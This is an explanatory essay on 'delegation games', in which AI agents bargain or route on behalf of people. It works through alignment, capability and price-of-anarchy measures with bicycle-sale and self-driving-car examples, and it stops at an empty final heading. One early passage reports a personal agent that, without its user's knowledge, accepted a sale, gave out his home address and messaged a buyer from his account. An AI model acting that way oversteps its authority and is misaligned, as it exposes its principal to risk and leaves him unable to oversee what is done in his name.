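# Delegation to machine agents that deal with one another on people's behalf

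## People, their machine representatives, and the games they play

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal on somebody's behalf over many steps, searching, writing messages and sometimes spending money. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Increasingly, the other party to a deal also has an agent (or representative), so two programs settle a matter between two people who take no part in the talks. Economists and computer scientists model such situations as games with two layers, the machines that act and the people affected by the result.

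Ana is willing to sell her used bicycle for anything above €150, and Ben is willing to pay up to €220 for one like it. Each tells an agent their limit, and the two agents agree on €165. Any price between the two limits is better for both people than no sale, so the agents have to settle how to divide the €70 difference. Ana comes away €15 better off and Ben €55, perhaps because Ana's agent has revealed her lowest price. Both would have done worse if the agents had refused to compromise, because there would have been no sale.

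*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a Toronto consumer technology reviewer, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, handle the bargaining. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer, arranged a pickup and given out Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew about none of this. The buyer had no agent, so the failure was between Robb and his own agent.

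People accept such risks for ordinary reasons. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect them to use AI agents for the same reasons they use human ones: the agent's time costs less than their own, it is better at the task, or they would rather stay anonymous. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained much about firms by the cost of using markets, that is, of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them. Software can do this work very cheaply, so people will also delegate jobs that hardly anyone would pay a broker to do, such as negotiating the price of a €165 bicycle.

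### The classical problem: one principal, one agent

Suppose Ana does hire a dealer, Carl, to sell her bicycle. Carl can sell to the first caller for €160, or he can look for a buyer who will pay €200, which would take time and effort that he counts as a €10 cost. If Ana pays him a flat fee, he has no reason to look. She cannot watch him work, which economists call hidden action. He also knows the market and she does not, which they call hidden information. Each problem makes the other worse, because when Carl comes back with €160, Ana cannot tell whether the bicycle was worth no more or he never tried to get more.

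The standard remedy is a contract that rewards results. Suppose Ana pays Carl 30 per cent of whatever he gets above €160. Hunting now earns him €12 for €10 of trouble, and Ana keeps €28 that she would otherwise have missed. The remedy gets more expensive when results depend partly on luck. If a hunt turns up the keen buyer only half the time, the same 30 per cent is worth €6 to Carl on average, and Ana has to offer at least half of the excess to make hunting worth his trouble. Carl also risks working for nothing, and if he dislikes risk he will ask for something extra. A good deal of contract theory concerns this tension between motivating an agent and sparing the agent the risk.

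In Carl's story, Ben appears only as a price. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, point out that the principal-agent literature typically has a single principal and a single agent. They acknowledge variants with more players, but know of no earlier work on what principals need in general to do well when their agents deal with one another. They call this situation a delegation game and distinguish problems of control, where an agent fails to act in line with its own principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together.

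Agents that faithfully serve their principals can still produce a result that those principals dislike. For example, each job applicant gains when software makes applying take almost no effort. But Shahidi and colleagues cite firms that now receive several times as many applications as in earlier years, and describe the result as congestion. This happened even though the software did what the applicants asked. Explaining it requires a little game theory.

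### Two versions of one bargain

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a player's plan of action. In a mixed strategy, the player picks among plans at random with fixed probabilities. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome.

Each agent has two strategies. It can concede, moving quickly towards a middling price, or hold out for a better one. We assume for now that each agent values outcomes exactly as its principal does. If both concede, the sale goes through at once and is worth 3 to each side. If only one holds out, it gets a very good price after some delay, and the payoffs are 4 for its side and 1 for the other. The game has two versions, which differ in what happens when both hold out. In the first, they waste a week and then agree on a middling price. In the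 second, the talks collapse and the bicycle isn't sold.

| Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Stubbornness delays the sale (prisoner's dilemma) | Stubbornness kills the sale (Chicken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| concedes | concedes | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| concedes | holds out | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| holds out | concedes | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| holds out | holds out | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

*Ana's payoff comes first in each pair.*

The first version has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, which is named after a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by testifying against the other. If Ben's agent concedes, Ana gets 4 when her agent holds out, instead of 3. If Ben's agent holds out, she gets 2 when hers does too, instead of 1. Holding out is therefore a dominant strategy for Ana's agent, meaning that it is better whatever the other agent does. The game is symmetrical, so holding out is dominant for Ben's agent as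 well. Both agents hold out, and each side gets 2.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Here it is the only one. It is also a poor one, because if both agents switched to conceding, both people would get 3. Such a switch is a Pareto improvement: it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Average welfare, the measure that Sourbut and colleagues use, adds up the payoffs and divides by the number of players,

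$$w(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(s),$$

where $s$ is the combination of strategies and $u_i(s)$ is player $i$'s payoff from it. The switch would raise it from 2 to 3. (Averaging across people assumes that a point means as much to Ana as to Ben, which is a substantial assumption.) Two agents that serve their principals perfectly thus lose a third of what was available. If Ana and Ben expected to trade every month, the threat of a stubborn agent next time might make conceding worthwhile today, but people who sell a bicycle to a stranger seldom have a next time.

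Changing one row turns the game into Chicken, named after two drivers who race towards each other to see who swerves. Holding out is no longer dominant, because against an opponent who also holds out it earns 0, while conceding earns 1. The game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. In one, Ana's agent holds out and Ben's concedes, and in the other the roles are reversed. Each agent prefers the equilibrium in which the other concedes. In a third equilibrium, each agent decides by tossing a fair coin. Either choice then earns 2 on average, so neither agent can do better by choosing differently, but a quarter of the time both hold out and there is no sale.

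Players can't tell from the definition of a Nash equilibrium which of the three to expect, which is known as the problem of equilibrium selection. A convention, such as sellers giving way, could settle it, as could a binding announcement by one side that it will not move. Without something like this, two perfectly rational agents may play their parts in different equilibria. If each picks the one that favours itself, both hold out and get nothing.

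### What changes when the agent is a machine

If a program replaces Carl, his commission loses its purpose. Contract theory assumes an agent with interests of its own that pay can influence, but a program earns no wage and has no free time to protect. The sellers and buyers who use one face a different problem, which is telling it what to do. According to Shahidi and colleagues, economists take the principal's preferences as known and ask how to stop the agent from shirking, while the designer of an AI agent must also find out what those preferences are. People cannot state their preferences in full, and the agent may misread the part they do state. This matters more for some tasks than for others. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so the agent needs to know how to trade one against the other. A buyer's agent has to know what the buyer wants in terms of light,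 parks, bedrooms and the age of the building. For the same reason, Ana's side of the bicycle deal is easier to delegate than Ben's.

Self-interest has moved from the agent to the company that supplies it. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A buyer whose broker takes money from the seller has reason to wonder whether the broker prefers any sale to a good price, and a buyer using a machine agent now has the same reason to wonder about whoever trains and configures it. Meta's plan does not prove that Muse steers anyone. Hidden action also has a counterpart, because the supplier decides how much computation goes into a customer's negotiation and also pays for it. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, route different tasks to different underlying models, some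 of which use less computing power than the company's top model, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI says its newer models do better on demanding tasks with less output, so using less computation need not mean worse results.

Unlike a human agent such as Carl, a machine agent can be copied. Ben can send copies of his agent to twenty sellers at once, which undermines the classical assumption that an agent's time is scarce. Copying also reduces hidden information. If Ben can get access to the model that bargains for Ana, he can practise against it repeatedly and learn how low it tends to go. With Carl, he could have learned this only through actual dealings. Copies also share weaknesses, so their mistakes do not average out as those of a thousand separate dealers might.

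Ana's instructions to a program exist as text, and the program can record what it does. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every action Muse takes leaves an audit trail. In principle, such records remove much of the hidden action that makes Carl hard to manage. But a log helps only if someone reads it in time, and Robb learned of his sale from the buyer who came to his door. Classical theory mostly treats the contract between principal and agent as private, but Ana's instructions also matter to Ben. If he could see that her agent will never go below €180, and could trust the agent to obey, he would have to bargain differently. However, he cannot see the instructions unless somebody shows him, and it is far from certain that a language model will follow its written instructions.

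The same model may also serve both sides. Muse runs on a model called Muse Spark, so if Ana and Ben are both Muse users, one model bargains for both of them. A human broker or lawyer in that position would have a conflict of interest. Constantin reports that Meta gives each user a separate virtual machine, which should keep Ana's lowest price from Ben's agent, but this doesn't make the two agents behave differently. Game theory ordinarily assumes that players choose independently, and two copies of a model with similar instructions may well not. That could help in the prisoner's dilemma, since copies that both concede get 3 each. It is a problem in Chicken, because the equilibria in which neither agent randomizes require one to yield and the other to stand firm. The copies then need some difference to settle which of them yields, even if it is only that one is buying and the other selling.

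Contract theory relies on courts to enforce what the parties agreed. If Carl pockets part of the price, Ana can sue him. If her agent is a program, she has to sue a person or company behind it, because the program has no money to pay her.

### From postmen to Muse

The idea of machines that bargain for people is older than language models. In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin imagined computers built by different owners, each programmed to serve its owner's interests, and asked what public rules of negotiation the designers should agree on beforehand. In one of their examples, two postmen can exchange letters before setting out so that both walk less, but a postman might hide a letter or invent one to get a better deal. Rosenschein and Zlotkin worked out in which kinds of task such lies help the liar, and looked for rules under which a self-interested program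 does best by being honest. In 1996, Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes at the MIT Media Lab presented Kasbah, an online marketplace where a seller gave an agent an asking price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline, and chose how fast the price should fall in between.

Those agents worked from numbers, inside marketplaces built for them. The personal agents of late 2026 take instructions in ordinary language and act through the email accounts, shops and payment services that people already use. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced one such agent on 8 September. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts a month and a half later. According to 财联社's *Meta财报带来惊喜* (2026), a Chinese newswire's account of Meta's October earnings call, about a quarter of those users use Muse every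 day and more than a quarter have bought something through it, with an average order above $200. Meta's figures imply that Muse had more than 2.5 million buyers within weeks. OpenAI launched Dots in September for customers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to its $20 subscribers and brought them to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, Forlini writes. Depending on what the user connects, Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a prompt.

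The speed surprised people in the payments business. In *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026), Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, calls the moment "a bit of a turning point." A year earlier, he says, he and others in the industry had expected agent shopping to grow out of communication protocols that take some technical skill to use, but it spread first through mass-market products. None of the published figures is a count of deals in which both sides had an agent, and much of this shopping may still be a program buying from an ordinary web shop. That could change, since Meta's stated long-term aim is a business network of Muse agents, starting with small and medium-sized firms. A shopper's Muse would then haggle with the shop's Muse.

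## The delegation game and its four measures

If a shopper's Muse and a shop's Muse strike a bad deal, there are several possible culprits. The shopper's agent may have wanted the wrong thing, or wanted the right thing and bargained badly, or two perfectly good agents may have got stuck with each other. Sourbut and colleagues built the delegation game to tell these cases apart. It consists of three things:

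$$D = (S, u, \hat{u}).$$

The set of outcomes is $S$, and each outcome $s$ lists one strategy for each agent. The agents' utility functions are collected in $u$, so $u_i(s)$ is the value that agent $i$ puts on outcome $s$. The principals' utility functions are collected in $\hat{u}$ (read "u-hat"). The agent game consists of $S$ and $u$, and the principal game consists of $S$ and $\hat{u}$. The agents play the agent game, but the principals receive the payoffs of the principal game. A machine's "utility" here only describes what it tends to choose, and implies nothing about whether it enjoys anything.

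The model greatly simplifies delegation by assuming that each principal has exactly one agent of their own and that only the agents act. It therefore doesn't fit a couple selling a house through one shared agent, and Ana can't overrule her agent during the talks. The game also begins after the principals have their agents, so it leaves out choosing an agent in order to influence the other side.

Problems of control and cooperation can each come from what the parties want or from how well they pursue it, which gives four measures.

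| | What they want | How well they pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | individual alignment | individual capability |
| **Cooperation** | collective alignment | collective capability |

### Two cars and two routes

In the paper's running example, two self-driving cars, each carrying one passenger, can take route A, the Autobahn, or route B, along the beachfront. A is worth 6 to each car and B is worth 2, but congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take A and by 2 if both take B. So each car gets 3 if both take A and 0 if both take B. If they split up, the one on A gets 6 and the one on B gets 2.

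A is the dominant strategy. A car that takes A earns 3 instead of 2 if the other car also takes A, and 6 instead of 0 if the other car takes B. Both cars therefore take A and average 3, though they would have averaged 4 if one had taken A and the other B. If each passenger values the journey exactly as their car does, control is perfect and the whole loss comes from a failure to cooperate.

On a single trip, splitting up gives the car on B 2 when it could have had 3, so it isn't a Pareto improvement. It becomes one if the cars take turns or toss a coin that both can see, because each then expects 4. A central dispatcher could also order one car onto B. But Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025) point out in *When Competition Helps* that a vehicle must have no reason to deviate from the route it receives, and that several companies may be planning routes at once.

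In a variation of this example, the first passenger loves the sea and values B at 6 and A at 2, with the same congestion penalties as before. Her car keeps its old utilities, and the second passenger still agrees with his car. This variation is not in the paper, where Sourbut and colleagues give the passengers other payoffs.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Cars' utilities | Passengers' utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
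| A | A | 3, 3 | −1, 3 |
| A | B | 6, 2 | 2, 2 |
| B | A | 2, 6 | 6, 6 |
| B | B | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

*The first number in each pair belongs to car 1 or its passenger.*

The cars' payoffs have not changed, so both still take A. The passengers get −1 and 3, an average of 1, whereas (B, A) would have given them 6 each. This time, better control would be enough to reach that outcome. If car 1 shared its passenger's preferences, B would be its dominant strategy and car 2 would still take A, so the cars would produce the best outcome for everyone even if both were entirely selfish.

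### Individual alignment

To measure how far car 1's preferences are from its passenger's, it is tempting to subtract one list of utilities from the other. That doesn't work, because the numbers are partly arbitrary. If we multiplied all of car 1's utilities by ten and added five, it would make exactly the same choices, even between gambles. The subtraction would nevertheless report a huge disagreement between the old car and the new one. We therefore have to normalise the utilities first, giving every list the same zero and the same unit:

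$$v_i = \frac{u_i - c_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \lVert u_i - c_i \rVert.$$

Here $c_i$ is a baseline, which we take to be the mean of $u_i$ over all outcomes. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the length of a list of numbers. We use the Euclidean norm: square the numbers, add them up and take the root. So $m_i$ measures how strongly agent $i$'s utilities vary, and $v_i$ is what remains after removing both the baseline and the strength. (An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes gets $v_i = 0$.) The same steps turn $\hat{u}_i$ into $\hat{v}_i$. Individual alignment is then

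$$IA_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{v}_i - v_i \rVert.$$

Two normalised lists can be at most 2 apart, so the score runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones.

Car 1's utilities, 3, 6, 2 and 0, have a mean of 2.75. The squares of the centred values add up to 18.75, so $m_1 = \sqrt{18.75} \approx 4.33$. The passenger's utilities, −1, 2, 6 and 4, happen to have the same mean, but the squares add up to 26.75, so $\hat{m}_1 = \sqrt{26.75} \approx 5.17$.

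| Outcome | Car 1, centred | Car 1, normalised | Passenger 1, centred | Passenger 1, normalised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0.25 | 0.058 | −3.75 | −0.725 | −0.783 |
| (A, B) | 3.25 | 0.751 | −0.75 | −0.145 | −0.896 |
| (B, A) | −0.75 | −0.173 | 3.25 | 0.628 | 0.802 |
| (B, B) | −2.75 | −0.635 | 1.25 | 0.242 | 0.877 |

The squared differences add up to about 2.83. The root is 1.68, half of that is 0.84, and $IA_1 \approx 0.16$.

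This number is easy to misread because unrelated preferences score 0.29, not 0.5. With mean-centring and the Euclidean norm, the distance equals $\sqrt{2 - 2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists, and 0.29 is the score at $\rho = 0$. At 0.16, the correlation is about −0.41, so the car is working against its passenger's tastes.

The score also depends on the norm. In an appendix, Sourbut and colleagues use a norm that counts only the largest difference in their own version of the example, and get an individual alignment of ⅓ for the first car. The Euclidean norm gives about 0.24 for the same pair. A single score therefore means little unless one knows how it was calculated, though one can still compare cars scored the same way.

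The choice to count all four outcomes equally is more debatable, since two competent cars would never produce (B, B). Sourbut and colleagues don't weight outcomes by equilibria because equilibria depend on how capable the agents are, so a measure of preferences would then partly reflect capability. That is a good reason if the aim is to diagnose the fault, but someone deciding whether to get into the car might prefer to give more weight to outcomes that could happen.

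### Individual capability

An agent is individually capable if it responds well to what the others do, judged by its own utilities. Let $\sigma$ be the strategies that the agents actually play, possibly at random, and $\sigma_{-i}$ those of everyone except agent $i$. Then

$$IC_i = \frac{u_i(\sigma) - \min_{\tau} u_i(\tau, \sigma_{-i})}{\max_{\tau} u_i(\tau, \sigma_{-i}) - \min_{\tau} u_i(\tau, \sigma_{-i})},$$

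where $\tau$ runs over all the strategies agent $i$ could have chosen. The numerator is how much better the agent did than its worst option, and the denominator is how much better it could have done. (If all its options are equally good, it scores 1.) The shortfall, $\epsilon_i = 1 - IC_i$, measures how far the agent is from a best response.

If car 2 is on A, car 1 gets 3 from A and 2 from B. If car 1 takes A seven times in ten, it averages 2.7 and scores 0.7. It would score the same with car 2 on B, although each mistake would then lose it 6 points instead of 1. The score doesn't show what caused the mistakes, which could be a bad map or too little computation. It also doesn't depend on what the passenger wants, so car 1 scores a perfect 1 for driving the sea-lover down the Autobahn.

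### Collective alignment

Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the agents' total welfare. The imaginary agent's normalised utility is $\mu$:

$$CA = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\,\lVert \mu - v_i \rVert, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_i (u_i - c_i)}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

The sum is a weighted average of the agents' distances from $\mu$, with more weight on agents whose preferences are stronger.

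Both cars have $m = 4.33$, so each has weight ½ and $\mu$ is the average of their normalised utilities: 0.058 for (A, A), 0.289 for each way of splitting up, and −0.635 for (B, B). Car 1's normalised utilities equal $\mu$ on (A, A) and (B, B), but differ from it by 0.462 on each of the other two outcomes because Car 1 prefers to have the Autobahn to itself. Its distance from $\mu$ is therefore $\sqrt{2 \times 0.462^2} \approx 0.65$. Car 2's distance is the same by symmetry, so $CA \approx 0.35$. This is slightly above the 0.29 for two equally strong but unrelated sets of preferences, because (B, B) is the worst outcome for both cars.

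The weights make collective alignment depend on the scale of each agent's utilities. If we multiply car 1's utilities by ten and leave car 2's unchanged, collective alignment jumps from 0.35 to 0.78, even though neither car's preferences have changed. Total welfare is now mostly car 1's welfare, so car 1 is close to $\mu$ and car 2's disagreement counts for little. A high score can therefore mean that the agents want similar things or that one agent's utilities are much larger than the others'.

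Applying the same formula to the passengers gives a score of only about 0.41 in the variation. Both passengers like (B, A) best, but they disagree about the other outcomes, and that disagreement lowers the score.

### The price of anarchy and collective capability

Similar preferences don't guarantee a good result. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for identical lost suitcases. The airline pays both the lower claim, adds a small bonus for whoever claimed less and takes a small amount from the other. Both want high claims, so their preferences are almost identical. But each gains by claiming slightly less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to make the lowest possible claim. Sourbut and colleagues prove that as the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment can approach 1 while nearly all the available welfare disappears.

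They needed a way to measure how well agents escape such traps, and they started from the price of anarchy. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, define it as the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best possible outcome. They had introduced it at a conference a decade earlier as the "coordination ratio". In their simplest case, two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. Choosing a link by coin toss is an equilibrium. Half the time both users choose the same link, which then carries 2 units. Otherwise each link carries 1, so the busier link carries 1.5 on average. A planner would assign the users to different links, so neither link would carry more than 1. The price of anarchy is therefore 3/2, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that with two identical links it stays at 3/2 for any number of users. For road networks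 with a standard formula for congestion delays, *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) gives an upper limit of 2.151.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou compared the optimum with the worst equilibrium because they wanted to measure the loss from having no coordination at all. Earlier work had used the best equilibrium, which implicitly assumes that somebody steers the players there. However, the worst equilibrium may be rare. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) works out a game whose good equilibrium has a cost of 1 and whose bad one has a cost of 2. If the players start from a random point and adjust, they reach the good one about 74 per cent of the time, so the average cost is 1.26.

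Players may also fail to reach any equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015) warns in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that a bound on equilibria then means little, but he shows that many known bounds still hold. Their proofs use the equilibrium assumption only to establish that no player would gain by switching alone to its part of the best overall plan. These bounds also cover players who learn by trial and error, as long as each does about as well over time as its best single fixed choice would have done. For example, when delay on every road grows linearly with traffic, total delay is at most 2.5 times the optimum, whether players reach an equilibrium or learn in this way.

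Another weakness of a ratio is that adding the same amount to both numbers changes it. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a stretch of road that every driver must use before choosing a route. Lengthening that stretch changes nobody's choice, but it pushes the ratio towards 1. In the two-car example, the ratio of best to worst is 4/3, but adding 10 to every utility lowers it to 14/13.

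Sourbut and colleagues avoid this by using differences in welfare. Collective capability, $CC$, is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which

$$w(\sigma) \ge w_{\epsilon} + CC \cdot (w_{\star} - w_{0}).$$

The left side is the average welfare that the agents achieve. On the right, $w_\star$ is the highest possible average welfare and $w_0$ is the average in the worst Nash equilibrium, so the bracket is the gap that cooperation could close. The starting point $w_\epsilon$ is the worst average among approximate equilibria, in which each agent may fall short of a best response by up to its own $\epsilon_i$. Adding a constant to all utilities or multiplying them all by the same factor cancels out.

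For the two cars, $w_\star = 4$ and $w_0 = 3$. If both always take A, their collective capability is 0. If they split up on half of their trips, they average 3.5 and their collective capability is 0.5. In the paper's appendix, the cars have individual capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the worst approximate equilibrium still has both on A, so $w_\epsilon$ is also 3. The formula is the same however the agents cooperate, whether by exchanging messages, following a custom or signing a binding agreement.

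Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge that one could model a pair of cars with a shared coin as playing a different game, in which splitting up is an equilibrium. They reject this model because it would hide the agents' ability to cooperate inside the payoffs, where one couldn't separate it from their alignment.

Their choice creates a problem when the cars split up. The car on B is making its worst possible response to a car on A, so judged on that trip alone, its individual capability is 0, even though it is doing its part in the best joint plan. The two scores make sense together only if individual capability describes how well the car does on its own. Sourbut and colleagues make a similar point about estimation, that watching agents only together doesn't reveal how well they would do alone, and vice versa. Anyone who wants both scores has to test the agents both alone and together, which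 would be a lot to ask of two competing companies.

### Five requirements

Sourbut and colleagues set out five requirements, or desiderata, that any such measures should meet:

1. The four measures can take any combination of values.
2. Individual alignment is 1 exactly when preferences are identical and 0 exactly when they are opposite. Collective alignment is 1 exactly when all players have identical preferences.
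3. Agents with full individual and collective capability achieve the highest agent welfare. If they are also fully aligned with their principals, the principals achieve their highest welfare too.
4. If players are perfectly collectively aligned, everyone can get their favourite outcome at once.
5. Rewriting the utilities without changing anyone's preferences leaves the individual measures alone. Rewriting them without changing which outcomes are better for the group leaves the collective measures alone.

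The measures can vary independently because alignment depends only on the payoffs, while capability depends on how the agents play. For example, the sea-loving passenger's arrival cut the first pair's individual alignment from 1 to 0.16 but left the other measures unchanged, because the cars' utilities and choices stayed the same. If the cars then learned to take turns, collective capability would rise with the same payoffs. Although the four measures are logically independent, they may well move together in practice, since training that helps a model understand what passengers want could also make it better at finding routes.

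The requirement about opposite preferences restricts the choice of norm. If one player scores three outcomes −1, 0 and 1, the opposite preferences are 1, 0 and −1. Under the norm that uses only the largest difference, a player with scores of 1, 1 and −1 is just as far from the first player, so would also count as perfectly opposed. The Euclidean norm doesn't have this flaw.

The third requirement holds only with a qualification. Fully capable, fully aligned agents guarantee the principals only a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which no principal could do better without another doing worse. Suppose that the passengers agree with their cars again, but the first is rushing to hospital, so all her utilities are ten times as large. Normalising removes the factor of ten, so individual alignment is still 1. The two ways of splitting up both average 4 for the cars, but for the passengers (A, B) averages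 31 and (B, A) only 13. Perfectly cooperative cars could still choose (B, A), which sends the passenger who is rushing to hospital along the beach.

The missing condition is calibration, which requires the ratio $\hat{m}_i / m_i$, the strength of a principal's preferences relative to its agent's, to be the same for every pair. If it is, the agents' best outcome is also the principals' best. But somebody must decide how much one person's hour counts against another's, and measuring the agents can't settle that. Shilov and colleagues argue that where people's scales aren't comparable, one should multiply their gains over a fallback position instead of adding them, though that choice is also a judgement about fairness.

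### An agent that errs in its principal's favour

If the sea-lover's car misreads the map and takes B, both passengers get 6, the best outcome in the table. The car has an individual alignment of 0.16 and, on this trip, an individual capability of 0. Read literally, the definition scores this mistake as perfect cooperation, with a collective capability of 1, because the cars' own average has risen from 3 to the maximum of 4.

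This doesn't refute the framework, but it does show that the scores should be used to judge many situations rather than one. They are meant to support guarantees across situations, and a car that misreads maps can't be relied on to keep making errors that happen to help. On a single trip the scores can be quite misleading, and an owner who saw only that the passenger was happy would have no reason to look for the two faults behind that result.

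Helpful errors can also be systematic. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) describes a journey of ten stages. At each stage, drivers choose between a road that always takes one unit of time and a road whose time equals the share of traffic on it. Selfish drivers all take the second road every time, and the journey takes 10 units. If each driver instead takes the constant road at one stage, with a tenth of the drivers doing so at each stage, everyone's journey takes 9.1 units. A driver who switched to the second road at every stage would need 9.0. Each driver's route therefore takes about 1 per cent longer than the fastest one available, but 9 per cent less time than when everyone drives selfishly.

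A navigation app could exploit this, because few people would notice a 1 per cent difference. But Cheng and Jiang also prove that small departures from the best route can do about as much harm as good. With linear delays on a general network, a tolerance of 1 per cent can raise or lower total travel time by roughly 10 per cent. Low individual capability is a risk because it makes the outcome less predictable, though the outcome may also be better.

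A related case is a car designed to minimise everybody's travel time, which gives up some alignment with its own passenger for the sake of the group. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026), total travel time on a small test network falls overall as the share of such cars grows. On an altered version of the network, though, adding them can increase total travel time, because the human drivers are still selfish and respond to the space that the unselfish cars leave.

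### A language model without stable preferences

All four measures assume that the agent has a utility function. Given the same passenger and roads, a language model may choose the beach when the request mentions the view and the Autobahn when it mentions time. No single $u_i$ then describes the model, so there is nothing to normalise or compare with $\hat{u}_i$. One could treat each wording as a separate agent with its own utilities, but the possible wordings are unlimited.

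Even stable behaviour wouldn't show how well an agent is aligned. A car that always chooses the best option by some utility function behaves exactly like a car with the opposite preferences that always chooses its worst option, yet individual alignment would be high for one and low for the other. Inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour requires an assumption about its competence, and vice versa. This is easy for a route planner with a written objective, but a language model's objective isn't written down anywhere.

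*Agent-based Modeling* (2026), which models how opinions spread, instead describes language-model agents by a fixed response rule that gives the probability of each reply. It doesn't require these agents to minimise any cost. All the agents incur costs, though, so one can still define a price of anarchy for the whole population.

The same approach works for delegation if one scores the agent's behaviour directly by the principal's utilities. Against a car on A, the sea-lover gets 6 from B and −1 from A. If her agent takes B seven times in ten under one wording, it delivers 70 per cent of what she could have gained; if it takes B twice in ten under another, it delivers 20 per cent. These percentages are usable measures of control and require no theory of the model's preferences. However, they combine alignment with capability, so her supplier can't use them to decide whether to teach the model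 more about its passengers or give it a better map.

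## How much people lose when control or cooperation fails

When both cars take the Autobahn, the sea-lover and the other passenger get an average payoff of 1, though they could have had 6 each. Their welfare regret, the gap between the best average payoff the principals could have had and the one they got, is 5. Sourbut and colleagues prove that welfare regret cannot exceed a limit that depends on the agents' scores for control and cooperation.

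### The upper limit, term by term

$$\hat w_\star - \hat w(\sigma) \le \underbrace{\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-IA_i)}_{\text{misalignment}} + r^*\Big(\underbrace{(w_0-w_\epsilon)}_{\text{individual error}} + \underbrace{(1-CC)(w_\star-w_0)}_{\text{failure to cooperate}}\Big) + \underbrace{R(\sigma)}_{\text{calibration}}$$

Symbols with hats belong to the principal game and the others to the agent game.

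The misalignment term comes from comparing the outcome that is best for the principals on average with the one the agents produced. If we judge both outcomes by agent $i$'s normalised utilities instead of its principal's, we may misjudge each by up to $K$ times the distance between the two sets of utilities. That distance is $2(1-IA_i)$, so the total error over both outcomes is at most $4K(1-IA_i)$. The constant $K$ relates the norm to the largest difference on any single outcome, and for the Euclidean norm we can take it to be 1. The formula then multiplies the error by $\hat m_i$, the strength of the principal's preferences, because the same misjudgement means a larger loss for a principal who cares more.

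Individual error can cost the agents as much as $w_0 - w_\epsilon$, the difference between their worst equilibrium and their worst approximate equilibrium. The cooperation term is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome that the agents failed to close. Both are in the agents' units, and $r^*$ converts them into the principals'. Each pair has its own exchange rate, $r_i = \hat m_i / m_i$, and $r^*$ can be any number between the lowest rate and the highest. The remainder corrects for applying one rate to everybody:

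$$R(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - r^*)\big(u_i(\hat s_\star) - u_i(\sigma)\big),$$

where $\hat s_\star$ is the outcome with the highest average for the principals. If all the rates are equal, the remainder is zero. A suitable $r^*$ also makes it zero when all the agents have identical preferences.

For the two cars whose passengers agree with them, every term except the cooperation term is zero. Both cars take A, so $CC = 0$ and the limit is $4 - 3 = 1$, which equals the passengers' loss.

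The limit is much higher for the sea-lover. Her preferences have strength 5.17 and her car's alignment is 0.16, so the misalignment term alone is about 8.7. The other terms add 0.9, for a total of 9.6. But the passengers' averages over the four outcomes range only from 1 to 6, so they could never lose more than 5, and a limit of 9.6 doesn't rule out any possible loss. The limit is this loose because it allows for the car and passenger disagreeing most about the two outcomes being compared. With the other terms unchanged, it would drop below 5 only if the car's alignment were above about 0.6.

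### What no agent can fix

Welfare regret compares the result with the best achievable outcome, which may itself be disappointing. Sourbut and colleagues therefore define ideal welfare, $w_+$, as the average the players would have if each could have their own favourite outcome at the same time. Each car would like the Autobahn to itself, so their ideal welfare is 6, while the best they can actually achieve is 4. Collective alignment limits the difference:

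$$w_+ - w_\star \le \frac{K\sum_i m_i}{n}(1 - CA).$$

For the cars the right-hand side is about 2.8, and the true gap is 2.

The same inequality holds for the principals if we use their utilities, and that version matters more. If two people both want the last seat on a train, better agents can't give it to both. The sea-lover and the other passenger have a collective alignment of only 0.41, so the inequality allows a gap of up to about 2.8, but their actual gap is zero because both like (B, A) best. Low collective alignment is therefore a reason to suspect that people's wishes conflict, but we have to check the payoffs to find out whether they do.

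### Losing nearly everything with nearly perfect agents

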